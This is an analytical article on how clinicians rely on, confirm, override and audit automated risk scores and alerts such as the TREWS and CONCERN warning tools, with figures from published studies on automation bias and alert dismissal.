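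Wrong advice can do far more damage than it did in the Michigan study. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product that got 30% of its suggestions wrong might not keep radiologists' trust for long.

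In a 2026 lung pathology trial, wrong AI advice cost doctors a correct answer in a smaller share of all assisted decisions than CORA's did, but that share doesn't show how well pathologists resist a wrong diagnosis when they get one. Pathologists read cases with and without AI, and *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations. In 0.2%, the pathologist had dropped a correct diagnosis for the software's wrong one. These percentages count every assisted reading, including those in which the software was right and could not have misled anyone. Counted the same way, the 17 answers that doctors lost to CORA's wrong advice are only 2.3% of 736 decisions, even though the resistance rate was 64.6%.

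In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure seemed to make the effects of automation bias more severe, though it didn't make the bias more frequent. People with more professional experience depended less on the software.

### More confidence, but perhaps no more accuracy

AICare, the tool that plots a patient's risk across visits, gives clinicians much more to explore than CORA does. Zhu and colleagues had 16 clinicians assess ten real patients each, five with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same records. With AICare, their average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5, and their reported workload fell from 47.5 to 41.6 out of 100.

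Accuracy did not change measurably, but the test was very weak because Zhu and colleagues could compare only eight clinicians, all from one kidney department. They were right in 62.5% of cases (25 of 40) without AICare and 72.5% (29 of 40) with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The five senior clinicians went from 14 to 20 correct out of 25, and the three junior ones from 11 to 9 out of 15.

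The difference is clearer in screen recordings of nine senior and three junior clinicians. The seniors hovered over points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as the juniors, and moved between the patient's history and current results about four times as often. The seniors took 132 seconds per case with AICare and 114 without it, while the juniors took 75 seconds with it and 111 without, but neither difference was statistically significant.

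Zhu and colleagues conclude that experts use the evidence to challenge the software, while novices use it to organise their thinking and may accept it too readily. This is plausible and fits the mammography results, but three people are too few to represent junior clinicians. The label "junior" is also doubtful, because only one of the eight people in the kidney department had five years' experience or less. Its junior group must therefore have included longer-serving staff, perhaps the department's two nurses.

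Higher confidence could be a benefit even if accuracy really stayed the same. A doctor who is usually right but hesitant may order tests she doesn't need or delay a treatment that should start now. Lower workload is also a benefit in itself. But doctors ask a colleague or repeat a test because they are unsure. Suppose a doctor makes 100 decisions, gets 30 wrong, and double-checks the 40 she is unsure of, of which 20 are wrong and 20 are right. If the software makes her feel sure about ten of the wrong ones and ten of the right ones, she avoids ten unnecessary checks but leaves ten more mistakes unchecked.

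So the benefit depends on whether a doctor becomes more confident only when she is right or about every decision. An average of 3.71 is consistent with either. There is some reason to worry, because *Stuck on Suggestions* found that people who felt more confident while using AI also relied on it more.

The AICare interviews suggest that seeing the evidence sometimes lowered trust, and for good reasons. One chief physician found that the written summary listed "digestive system disease" as a factor for a patient whose record showed none. Another distrusted the model because it gave high importance to cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, and she thought this contradicted medical knowledge. By contrast, an attending physician said the model "opened up my thinking" because it gave weight to sodium and parathyroid hormone, which she didn't usually focus on. She couldn't tell from the screen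 alone whether she had learned something useful or picked up a quirk of the model.

### Ranking answers is not relying on them

Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, compared OpenAI's o3 model with its tools switched on, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o, which gave answers without reasoning. Only the first was agentic, meaning it could use tools such as a literature search or a clinical calculator as it worked, without being told to. It also showed the doctor each step.

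Three doctors reviewed 315 cases from medical exams, textbooks and similar sources. They judged the reasoning of the two o3 versions, then ranked the final answers of all three systems by how willing they would be to adopt them. The doctors made no diagnoses or treatment decisions of their own, so "reliance" in this study means that a doctor ranked an answer first.

The doctors preferred the agentic reasoning in 84.1% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines, but the agentic system's answers were correct in 34.9% of cases. The doctors ranked its answer first in 23.9% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 27.4% for o3 without tools. Yan and colleagues call this over-reliance. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much stronger.

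That label is too strong, because the doctors had to rank the answers from first to third. If all three were wrong, one still had to come first, even if the doctor would never have acted on it. The ranking also distorts the rate of the opposite error. The doctors failed to put o3 without tools first in 52.9% of the cases where it was right, but if the agentic version was also right, only one of them could be ranked first. The study is good evidence that doctors like to see a system look things up, but it can't show whether they would make better decisions with it.

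### What clinicians on the wards say

The 20 doctors and nurses whom Henry and colleagues interviewed about TREWS, the sepsis monitor, attached little importance to seeing why it had flagged a particular patient. All had used it for at least six months. None fully understood the model, and they didn't think understanding its logic in an individual case would change their decisions. They had come to trust it by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues or department heads recommend it, and learning how its developers had validated it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study looked like her own.

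Evidence may still have been important to them. At the hospital's request, TREWS raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction. By then, a doctor could usually find something wrong by examining the patient, so she could check the alert without studying the model's reasons. They might also have cared more about a display that offered more than stars.

CONCERN is designed to predict deterioration early, so clinicians have fewer signs of it to find at the bedside. It uses patterns in nurses' records, such as more frequent notes or vital-sign checks, which tend to appear when a nurse is worried. A green, yellow or red circle shows the patient's risk. Clicking on it opens a page that shows the five categories of information behind the prediction, their relative importance and the relevant entries.

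Schwartz and colleagues interviewed eight nurses, eight doctors and a physician assistant who had worked with CONCERN for one to six months. Many wanted to know why a patient was marked yellow or red. They often hoped for one value that explained the colour, but no single value can accurately explain the output of a model that combines many inputs. Those who treated the colour as one more piece of information felt less need for an explanation.

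These clinicians mostly judged CONCERN by whether it matched their own judgment. Their trust rose when it did and fell when it didn't, for example when a nurse was worried about a patient with a green circle. Judging the software this way reduces clinicians' trust in the cases where it might have given them new information.

Some nurses had also changed how they wrote their notes, or said they would, so that the colour would match their own impression. If a worried nurse adds comments until the circle turns red, a doctor may take the red circle as independent support for her concern when it partly reflects that same concern.

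Experience with real outcomes is a better guide than agreement, but it builds up slowly. On the invented ward, where 25% of flags are correct, a nurse who answers 20 flags should expect five to be right, but she could easily see two or eight by chance and conclude that the software is right 10% or 40% of the time. A validation study with thousands of patients gives a much more reliable estimate, if its patients resemble hers. Clinicians in both sets of interviews asked for this kind of published evidence, and those who used CONCERN also gave weight to colleagues' stories about patients whom an early warning had helped.

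The two sets of interviews are small, and people are not always good at explaining why they trust something. The TREWS hospital also had unusually high adoption and close contact with the developers. Still, the interviews show that a clinician usually has an opinion of the software before she opens the list of factors.

### Judging first, and what it costs

One remedy for over-reliance is to make clinicians record their own judgement before they see the risk score. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function. A surgeon, for example, would enter "sepsis unlikely" before the score appeared, so the score should have less influence on her first impression. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which this approach reduced over-reliance.

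Answering before seeing the AI's advice clearly doesn't fully protect doctors from being misled, because every doctor in the CORA study answered first and 17 right answers were still abandoned for wrong advice. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer immediately, so it can't show whether answering first kept that number down. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison, in a randomised trial of different ways for clinicians to work with AI on a diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. This suggests that the order is not decisive, at least for average accuracy.

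Judging before seeing the score also takes time, and how much depends on how the software works. If a doctor is already assessing a patient and opens a tool for advice, writing down her view first might take an extra 20 seconds. But an alert arrives unasked, and by the time she reads it she already knows the software has flagged the patient. To judge before any alert, staff would have to assess everyone in advance. On the invented ward of 1,000 patients, 20 seconds each comes to more than five and a half hours, compared with about 21 minutes for the 64 patients with flags. A hospital could hide the score and its reasons until the doctor has examined a flagged patient, but she would still know about the flag.

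Another approach is to make the evidence easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem from scratch. This may be much of the reason a link can help where a heatmap doesn't. A clinician can confirm that a patient's lactate is high by opening the laboratory report, which takes seconds, but working out whether 115 inputs justify a sepsis flag could take longer than examining the patient.

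People may not open the evidence if it is on another page. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time. In their own experiment, 208 members of the public decided whether to accept an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, and could open the evidence on the same screen. Participants found the evidence the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong, but they used it less when the system also gave a written explanation. Those who trusted the system more relied more on the explanation, while those who trusted it less relied more on the evidence. Assessing a patient is different from checking a news claim, but clinicians may also use the record less if designers put a fluent summary above the links to it.

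Hospitals can also tell clinicians how often the software is wrong, and for which patients. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy for automation bias. The doctors in the CORA study had no such help, and nobody told them whether CORA's answers were right, so they couldn't learn when to doubt it.

Chanda and colleagues suggest a narrower safeguard, an explicit check before a doctor changes her answer. The software might ask her to point to the sentence that proves her first answer wrong. In their study, this would have interrupted the 133 decisions (about 18% of the total) in which a doctor switched between a right and a wrong answer, plus any switches from one wrong answer to another. That would take much less of doctors' time than slowing down every decision. But 110 of those 133 changes were improvements,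 so the check would raise accuracy only if it were nearly five times as likely to stop a bad change as a good one.

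## How clinicians confirm, change or dismiss an automated label

Suppose software flags a surgical patient for possible sepsis at 14:10. By midnight, the surgeon may have dismissed that flag, a nurse may have seen a second one, and the night doctor may be unsure which flag to trust. The software can help the night doctor only if it records each step, so that the doctor can tell a flag someone has read and rejected from one nobody has opened.

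### The states of a flag

| State | What has happened | What should come next |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | The score crossed the threshold | Someone opens the flag |
| Opened | A clinician has looked at it | She answers it |
| Confirmed | She agrees that the patient has sepsis | Treatment |
| Dismissed | She disagrees | The flag stays quiet until her answer expires or the patient changes |
| Deferred | She wants more information first | A reminder when it arrives, or when time runs out |
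| Expired | Her answer has reached its time limit | The software checks the score again |
| Raised again | The score is still high, or new data have arrived | Someone opens the flag and sees the earlier answer |

TREWS offers all three answers and prompts a provider (in US hospitals, a doctor or another clinician who can diagnose and prescribe) to choose one after each alert. Its page has separate sections for the nurse's assessment, the provider's evaluation and the treatment. Henry and colleagues write that everyone can see all three sections, but each user can do only the tasks within their scope of practice, meaning those their profession and job allow. For example, a nurse can view the treatment section, but only a provider can place orders there.

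Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts. Providers entered an evaluation for 53% of them within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. The final rate is unusually high, since most such systems have reported response rates between 6% and 45% or need dedicated staff to answer alerts. Still, almost half of the alerts had no recorded evaluation after an hour, which is a long time in sepsis. Some of those patients may already have been getting antibiotics, because doctors can treat a patient without using the TREWS page. In other cases, a doctor may have opened the alert without entering an evaluation. Those alerts can be distinguished from ones nobody saw only if the software records the opening as a separate step.

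Sepsis Watch, which Duke University Hospital introduced in its emergency department in 2018, sorts patients into lists. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes four of them. Every new arrival starts under "Triage". Patients who need further evaluation go to "Monitoring", and the others go to "Screened". A nurse from the rapid response team phones the emergency doctor about every patient who has sepsis or a high risk of it. A patient goes on the "Treatment" list only after the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge, has independently reviewed and confirmed the case.

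### How long an answer lasts

The first version of Sepsis Watch had a "snooze" option that took a patient off the screen for 12 hours. A patient who looked well and was snoozed at 08:00 could have become septic at noon and stayed hidden until 20:00. The second version removed the snooze and kept every patient visible on one of the four lists.

Other hospitals have silenced alerts for very different periods. Houston Methodist, a hospital system in Texas, gave nurses 15 minutes to reassess the patient before the alert fired again (*“Snooze” Button Added for Sepsis BestPractice Advisory (BPA)*). At the Boston hospital group Partners HealthCare, a clinician who acknowledged a sepsis alert silenced it for 48 hours. If a false warning persisted for two days, the Houston rule could interrupt staff up to 192 times and the Boston rule only once. Fifteen minutes is about right for walking to the bed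 and checking the patient, but far too short for a doctor who has already done so and disagrees with the alert.

The danger of suppressing alerts for a long time depends on which alerts can still appear. Partners HealthCare's *PHS Sepsis Best Practice Alert (BPA) Criteria and Logic* sets out three levels of alert. The lowest combines a possible infection with abnormal vital signs, the middle one adds a sign of organ dysfunction, and the highest is for septic shock. Acknowledging an alert suppresses others at the same level or below, but higher-level alerts can still appear.

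The surgical patient's fever and lactate of 3.8 would trigger a middle-level alert. If the surgeon acknowledged it on Tuesday afternoon and the patient's kidneys started to fail that night, the sharp rise in creatinine would not trigger another alert until Thursday, because it is also a middle-level sign. A systolic blood pressure that stayed below 90 for more than three hours would trigger one sooner, but by then the patient would be much sicker. A safer rule would send a new alert when a second organ fails, even if the surgeon has already acknowledged the first.

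Software that uses a continuous score needs a different rule for reopening a flag. If it raises a new flag whenever the score crosses the 0.50 threshold, a patient whose score hovers there will trigger repeated flags. The software could instead wait for a rise of 0.10, but the developers must decide what to measure the rise from. Suppose the surgeon dismisses a flag at 0.54 and the score then climbs by 0.03 an hour. A rule that compares each new score with the score at dismissal will fire after four hours, at 0.66, while one that compares it with the previous hour's score will never fire.

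A deferral also needs a time limit. Without one, if the surgeon pauses the flag until a repeat lactate result arrives and the laboratory loses the sample, the flag could stay paused indefinitely.

### What colleagues see and who can reverse it

When the surgeon changes the label to "sepsis unlikely", the software could remove its own score from the screen. The night doctor would then see only her judgement and would not know that the score had since risen. If the software shows both labels with equal prominence, he has to work out which is newer. One line could solve both problems: "Sepsis unlikely (surgeon, 15:25, score then 0.54). Score now 0.66."

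Clearing a flag can also remove it for people who never saw it. *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (Northern Light Health, 2025) describes emergency departments where a possible case turns the patient's room red on the tracking board, and staff can remove the alert by marking the event complete. If nothing replaces the red cell, a colleague looking at the board can't tell whether staff treated the patient or rejected the alert, or whether there was ever an alert. By contrast, *Alert to Action* describes a checklist and timer at Ochsner, a US health system, that are visible across care settings, so a ward team receiving a patient from the emergency department can see what still needs to be done.

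Hospitals also have to decide who can reverse a dismissal. If only the surgeon can do it, a nurse who sees the patient getting worse at 02:00 has to find the surgeon first. If everyone can cancel flags, one hurried click could silence a correct warning for the whole team. One sensible compromise is to let more people raise concerns than dismiss them. In New South Wales, for example, a senior doctor must authorise any change to a patient's alarm limits, but patients and their families can call for an urgent review.

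The effort needed to confirm, change or dismiss a flag may matter as much as who is permitted to do so. If dismissing a flag takes one click and confirming it opens a long order form, a busy doctor has a reason to dismiss it. Requiring an explanation for every dismissal may only push her towards whichever button lets her carry on.

### Overrides that were really postponements

In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert for primary care doctors whose patients had chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled high blood pressure. The alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the patient's chart, with a drug order and a blood test already ticked. The doctor had to accept, override or defer it before continuing. Overriding the alert required a reason from a list, but the doctor could defer it without one by clicking "remind me next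 visit".

The alert fired 1,243 times. Doctors deferred it 182 times (14.6%) and overrode it 742 times (59.6%), for these reasons:

| Reason for override | Number | Share of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 | 38.1% |
| Will review chart | 188 | 25.3% |
| Will discuss with patient | 179 | 24.1% |
| Other | 81 | 10.9% |
| Will order different dose | 11 | 1.5% |

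The top three reasons account for about seven in eight overrides, and none of them means that the recommendation was wrong. Doctors mostly said they would do something else first. This is unsurprising, because the alert often appeared before the doctor had seen the patient. One doctor wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". Another asked for the removal of an alert that "STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT".

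The alert seems to have worked despite the 742 overrides. In a randomised trial, doctors who saw it ordered what it recommended in 49.9% of cases, compared with 34.6% in a comparison group for whom it fired silently, without appearing on screen. Blood pressure also improved more among patients whose doctors saw the alert. Counting the overrides as rejections would have suggested that the alert had failed.

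Accepting the alert was not a reliable sign of agreement either. Doctors still had to sign a suggested order after accepting it, and they signed only 33% of accepted orders to start an ACE inhibitor, a common blood-pressure drug, and 12% of those to change its dose. Samal and colleagues think the doctors changed their minds before signing. Some may also have clicked "accept" because it was the quickest way into the chart. In four cases a doctor seems to have signed a drug order by mistake. One patient noticed losartan, another blood-pressure drug, on a visit summary and wrote to say they had never taken it.

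The software could also use the doctor's reason for an override to prompt follow-up. If a doctor chooses "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" and nobody has entered a new reading by the end of the visit, the software could remind her then. Without that reminder, a doctor who forgot left the same record as one who took the reading and found it normal.

### Reason codes and free text

Doctors also typed 98 comments on the hypertension alert, and these were often more useful than the codes. The comment "angioedema to ACE!" meant that the recommended type of drug had previously caused dangerous swelling. "Does not have CKD" disputed the diagnosis of kidney disease, and "Not PCP" meant that the alert had reached the wrong doctor. These problems need different fixes. However, someone has to read the comments to find them, and not every comment was informative (one was just "x").

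Requiring a minimum length is a crude way to prevent meaningless override reasons. When staff at Western Health, a hospital group in Melbourne, change a patient's alarm limits, the software requires a reason of at least 20 characters. This rule would block "x" and accept "usual for this patient", but it would also reject "angioedema to ACE!", which has only 18 characters.

Fixed codes are easier to count, but every hospital has its own. For the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, gathered reasons from 30 articles and six organisations, and grouped them into six domains:

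| Domain | Examples from real systems |
|---|---|
| The advice does not apply to the patient | "Patient not eligible", "Medical contraindication" |
| It arrived in the wrong context | "I have not yet seen the patient", "Snooze" |
| The clinician or patient disputes the evidence | "Physician objection to guidelines" |
| They are concerned about the effect on health | "Benefit outweighs risk", "Potential side effects" |
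| It conflicts with the patient's preferences or values | "Cultural concerns", "Anxiety/fear" |
| It is not convenient or feasible | "Cost concerns", "Patient access issues" |

The taxonomy is for people who analyse overrides. A hospital would map its own codes to the taxonomy's domains and could then compare its results with another hospital's. Boxwala and colleagues consider the wording too general to show to clinicians, and they have not formally validated the categories.

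Postponements don't have their own domain. "Snooze" is in the wrong-context domain, while "Defer 6 months due to acute comorbidity" is in the domain for advice that does not apply to the patient. A hospital that wants to count deferrals should therefore store the clinician's response (confirmed, dismissed or deferred) separately from the reason for it.

The taxonomy also fits recommendations better than risk scores. The surgeon accepts that her patient's pulse and white-cell count are high but thinks pain and steroids explain them. The nearest category is probably "Recipient does not agree with or trust the recommendation", which would group her with doctors who distrust the software in general. For a sepsis flag, a code such as "values correct, other cause" would be more informative, especially alongside a code for "a value is wrong".

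### Changing the threshold for one patient

Some patients set off the same warning every day for a reason that won't change. For example, a man with chronic lung disease might have a usual oxygen saturation of 89%, while his hospital calls its emergency team for anything below 90%. His doctor can lower his limit to 86% instead of dismissing each alert. This decision applies to all his later readings, which no doctor has seen yet.

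A breathing-rate limit raised for one cause also applies to any later cause of fast breathing. If a patient usually breathes 28 times a minute and a doctor raises the limit to 32, pneumonia could push the rate to 31 without anyone getting a call.

The UK's NEWS2, the 2017 update of the National Early Warning Score, has one common exception built in. It uses a separate oxygen scale for patients whose chronic lung disease puts them at risk of retaining carbon dioxide, according to *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*. The usual threshold of five points could produce more calls than the doctors on duty can handle, so some hospitals let senior ward nurses hold back a call, for instance if the patient already has a treatment plan. Nurses can also call a doctor about a patient who scores below five but worries them.

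*Exploring modifications to rapid response systems in Norwegian hospital units* found that some units had adjusted how they use the score. Two exempted patients in palliative care or with limits on their treatment. Eight set the frequency of observations case by case, sometimes at fixed intervals. With a fixed interval, nurses may not check a patient more often when the score rises, although prompting more frequent checks is one of the score's purposes.

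Between the Flags, the system used in New South Wales, has coloured zones for each vital sign. In hospital, a reading in the yellow zone can lead to a clinical review within 30 minutes, and one in the red zone requires a call to the rapid response team. NSW Health's *Recognition and management of patients who are deteriorating* (2025) lets a doctor change the zone limits after assessing the patient, if the senior doctor responsible authorises it. The new limits must match the patient's usual readings, allow for the expected course of the illness or recovery, or make deterioration easier to detect.

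An "acute" alteration lasts up to 12 hours, after which the standard limits return. A "chronic" alteration, for a condition that has lasted more than three months, can last for the whole episode of care, with regular reviews. The state cut the maximum duration of acute alterations from 12 hours to eight in 2020 and restored it to 12 in 2025. A shorter maximum protects patients whose doctors forget about the change, but the alteration can then expire overnight. One made at 20:00 would end at 04:00 under the eight-hour rule and at 08:00, when the day staff are back, under the 12-hour rule.

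Western Health's *Observations* (2023) describes how to alter a patient's vital-sign limits in software. The user selects a vital sign, chooses "acute" or "chronic", and enters the new values with a duration or review period. The user then names the authorising doctor and types the reason. Colleagues can see the altered limits on the observation chart. The software displays a review time for a chronic alteration, but the old limits return only if somebody restores them.

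### What happened to patients with altered limits

Estimates of how often doctors alter limits vary widely, partly because hospitals have different limits to alter. In *The Use of Altered Rapid Response Calling Criteria*, Crouch, Trahair and Aitken (2020) found changes to the criteria for calling the emergency team in 768 of 45,912 admissions (1.7%) at a Brisbane hospital. The Royal Adelaide Hospital's chart also had milder limits, at which staff should call a senior ward nurse or the patient's own team. In *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts*, Flabouris, Nandal and colleagues (2015) found that 44.2% of 206 patients there had at least one altered limit during their stay.

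The Adelaide study also shows what happened after each reading that passed a standard limit:

| Who staff should call | Readings past the limit | Limit altered | Call made | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior ward nurse | 2,330 | 624 | 383 | 1,323 |
| Patient's own team | 825 | 314 | 180 | 331 |
| Emergency team | 285 | 120 | 99 | 66 |
| Total | 3,440 | 1,058 | 662 | 1,720 |

In half of the cases, staff neither made a call nor recorded an altered limit. They may often have had a good reason, but they didn't record it in the chart. A hospital that reviewed only the altered limits would miss the larger group of warnings that staff passed over.

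Patients with altered limits die more often. In Brisbane, 9.5% of them died in hospital, compared with 1.1% of all admissions, and 0.9% had a cardiac arrest, compared with 0.2%. But the patients with altered limits were about ten years older, and their much longer stays gave doctors more time to alter a limit. When staff called the emergency team to these patients, only 27% of the alterations came before the call, so most alterations could not have delayed it. In Adelaide, 65.5% of the 29 patients who died had an altered limit, compared with 40.7% of the survivors, but 28 of the 29 had an order not to attempt resuscitation.

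Baylis and colleagues' *Frequency of and associations with alterations of medical emergency team calling criteria* (2024) found that, even after statistical adjustment, patients with altered limits in a Melbourne emergency department had 3.87 times the odds of dying within 72 hours (95% confidence interval 2.08 to 6.70). But adjustment can account only for recorded differences, and a doctor may alter the limits partly because of how ill the patient looks.

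Monash Health's *Modifications to MET Call Criteria* (2024), a literature search by a hospital library, summarises several smaller studies that disagree. In 2021, Sprogis and colleagues found no link between altered limits and harm, but only 26 of their 430 patients had altered limits. In 2023, Chinthamuneedi and colleagues reported that adverse events occurred in 93.3% of patients who passed their altered limits and 3.8% of those who didn't. They concluded that altering limits harms safety, but the comparison is weak evidence for that because anyone who passes a more extreme limit is likely to be very ill. They also found that patients with altered limits needed the emergency team as often as everyone else. That could mean the alterations had no effect, or that they reduced an unusually high rate of calls to normal.

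A hospital could find out whether altered limits delay help by still checking readings against the standard limits without alerting staff, as the hypertension trial did for its comparison group. It could then review the patients whose readings fell between the standard and altered limits.

### A complete audit record

The records in the Brisbane study also had gaps. Interns and residents, the most junior doctors, ordered 22.8% of the alterations, but Crouch and colleagues could not reliably tell whether these doctors had asked a senior doctor first. They also found no record of anyone later reviewing an alteration.

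Here is an audit record for the invented sepsis patient that would avoid such gaps. The surgeon first defers the flag, then dismisses it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Patient | Identifier and admission number |
| Flag | Possible sepsis, raised at 14:10 |
| Calculation | Score 0.62, threshold 0.50, model version 3.1 |
| Inputs | Lactate 3.8 mmol/L (sampled 09:30), pulse 112, breathing rate 24, temperature 38.3 °C, and all other inputs, with links to the original entries |
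| Display | Label and score, with stars beside lactate and heart rate |
| Recipients | Ward nurse and surgeon, 14:11 |
| Opened | Surgeon, 14:22; opened the lactate report at 14:23 |
| First answer | Deferred at 14:25 until a repeat lactate arrives, or until 16:25 at the latest |
| New data | Lactate 2.4 mmol/L (sampled 14:40, reported 15:20); new score 0.54 |
| Second answer | Dismissed at 15:25 |
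| Reason code | Values correct, other cause |
| Free text | "Pain and steroids explain pulse and white cells. Lactate falling after fluids." |
| Responsibility | Entered and authorised by the surgeon |
| Label | Changed from "possible sepsis" to "sepsis unlikely" |
| Effect | Flag cleared for all staff; score still visible; threshold unchanged |
| Expiry | 03:25, or earlier if the score reaches 0.64 or systolic pressure falls below 100 |
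| Later events | Raised again at 22:40 with a score of 0.66; night doctor confirmed sepsis at 22:52 and ordered antibiotics at 22:55 |

If the software kept only the final answer, the surgeon would seem to have ignored the flag for 75 minutes. The full record shows that she opened it after 12 minutes and waited for a test, which could matter a great deal if anyone later questions her care. The display field is necessary because a software update may change the page, and without that field nobody could reconstruct what she saw.

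Hospitals also need these records for unanswered flags, and they need to keep the records when they replace the software. Henry and colleagues could not directly compare TREWS with the hospital's older sepsis alert because they had no records of the older alerts.

Even a complete record doesn't show whether the surgeon read the lactate report carefully, only that it was on her screen at 14:23. The night doctor's diagnosis doesn't prove the surgeon wrong, because the patient could have developed sepsis in the seven hours after she dismissed the flag.

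## Whether clinicians are right when they overrule a score

A dismissed flag shows that a clinician disagreed with the software. To find out whether the clinician was right, researchers have to track what happened to the patient. TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis monitor, has the largest set of recorded disagreements.

### 17,599 dismissed alerts

Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, studied the system at five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. Clinicians evaluated 28,243 of its 31,591 alerts and confirmed 10,644. The researchers then searched the records for patients who had had sepsis, meaning signs of a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction within 48 hours of each other. They found 7,603 among the evaluated patients, and clinicians had confirmed the alert for 5,388 of them (71%). The other figures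 in this table follow by subtraction:

| Clinician's answer | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 | 50.6% |
| Dismissed | 2,215 | 15,384 | 17,599 | 12.6% |
| Total | 7,603 | 20,640 | 28,243 | 26.9% |

Clinicians gave the right answer 73.5% of the time. They would have scored 73.1% by dismissing every alert without reading it, so the share of right answers is a poor test of their judgement.

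Clinicians' answers helped distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it. An evaluated patient had a 26.9% chance of sepsis, and that chance was nearly twice as high after a confirmation and less than half as high after a dismissal. But the answers may partly reflect the software's own estimate, because the TREWS page showed a probability of sepsis. A clinician who confirmed the high estimates and dismissed the low ones would also have sorted patients fairly well. Researchers would have to compare patients with the same score to see what clinicians added.

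Clinicians left 3,348 alerts unanswered, and 430 of those patients (12.8%) had sepsis, almost the same share as among the dismissals. If clinicians had ignored alerts at random, the share would have been closer to 27%. Many of the unanswered alerts were probably silent dismissals, in which a clinician looked at the patient, saw nothing worrying and didn't record a response.

Fast dismissals weren't the careless ones either. The published counts allow a breakdown by the time between the alert and the dismissal:

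| Time to dismissal | Dismissed | Had sepsis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 hour | 10,584 | 1,181 | 11.2% |
| 1 to 3 hours | 3,811 | 451 | 11.8% |
| 3 to 6 hours | 1,288 | 173 | 13.4% |
| More than 6 hours | 1,916 | 410 | 21.4% |

Late dismissals may have involved harder cases. But the question in TREWS is whether the patient has sepsis now, and after six hours some patients may already have improved on antibiotics, which could have made "no" a reasonable answer.

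### Which septic patients clinicians dismissed

Henry and colleagues looked more closely at 2,463 septic patients for whom the alert could have made a difference. These patients had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within 24 hours after it, and a clinician had evaluated each alert within three hours. To be surer that the patients had sepsis, the researchers also required at least four days of antibiotics, or treatment that continued until death or transfer. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of the alerts (28.9%).

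After statistical adjustment, clinicians were 28% more likely to dismiss the sepsis alert if the patient lacked the typical signs, meaning the patient had no more than one of a raised lactate, an abnormal white-cell count and an abnormal temperature. They were 46% more likely to dismiss it if the patient was severely ill overall, and 31% less likely if the patient was over 70. Both kinds of mistake are easy to understand. A doctor who expects a fever will doubt an alert about someone without one, and in a very sick patient there is usually another explanation for the abnormal values. But an alert could be most useful for these patients, because a doctor is less likely to think of sepsis unprompted.

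Clinicians were also about 20% more likely to dismiss alerts for septic patients in the evening and at night. Henry and colleagues suggest that busy clinicians may find it quicker to dismiss an alert than to evaluate the patient and complete the page. This result is less reliable than it looks, because the adjusted figure for the day shift is also above average, at 12%, and three shifts that cover the whole day can't all be above average. In the unadjusted figures, only the night shift clearly differs, with 15% more dismissals.

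Clinicians in the emergency department were less than half as likely as those on the wards to dismiss a TREWS alert for a patient with sepsis. Clinicians who had answered another TREWS alert in the previous 30 days were about a third less likely to do so than those who hadn't. These differences could reflect better judgement, perhaps from practice, or only a greater readiness to click "confirm". Everyone in this analysis had sepsis, so a clinician who confirmed every alert without looking would have been right every time. Distinguishing the two explanations would require the matching figures for patients without sepsis.

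The search for sepsis can wrongly count dismissals as mistakes. Some other illnesses look like sepsis in the records, and if a patient became septic two days after a dismissal, it would count as a mistake even if the clinician had been right at the time. The search can also miss real mistakes. It relied partly on doctors' orders as evidence that they suspected an infection, so if a doctor wrongly dismissed an alert and ordered no tests, the patient's sepsis might not have been counted.

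These errors could substantially change the 12.6% share of wrong dismissals. If a fifth of the 2,215 patients didn't have sepsis when the clinician dismissed the alert, the share would be 10.1%. If the search missed sepsis in 5% of the other 15,384 patients, it would be 17.0%.

### How many missed cases are too many?

Whether 12.6% is acceptable depends on what treatment would have done for these patients. Suppose that treating a patient who has sepsis brings a benefit B, and treating one who doesn't has a cost C. The cost includes side effects, antibiotic resistance and the large volumes of fluid in standard sepsis treatment, which can be dangerous for people with heart failure or kidney disease. If the chance of sepsis is p, then

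expected gain from treating = p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is negative, and dismissing the alert is the better choice, when

p < C ÷ (C + B)

If the benefit of treating sepsis is nine times the harm of unnecessary treatment, the limit is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. The TREWS dismissals, at 12.6%, exceed that limit as a group. If the benefit is only four times the harm, the limit is 20% and the dismissals fall within it. The break-even ratio is about seven to one, because clinicians spared about seven patients unnecessary treatment for each septic patient they dismissed. Sensible doctors could therefore agree on all the numbers in the table and still disagree about whether the dismissals were right.

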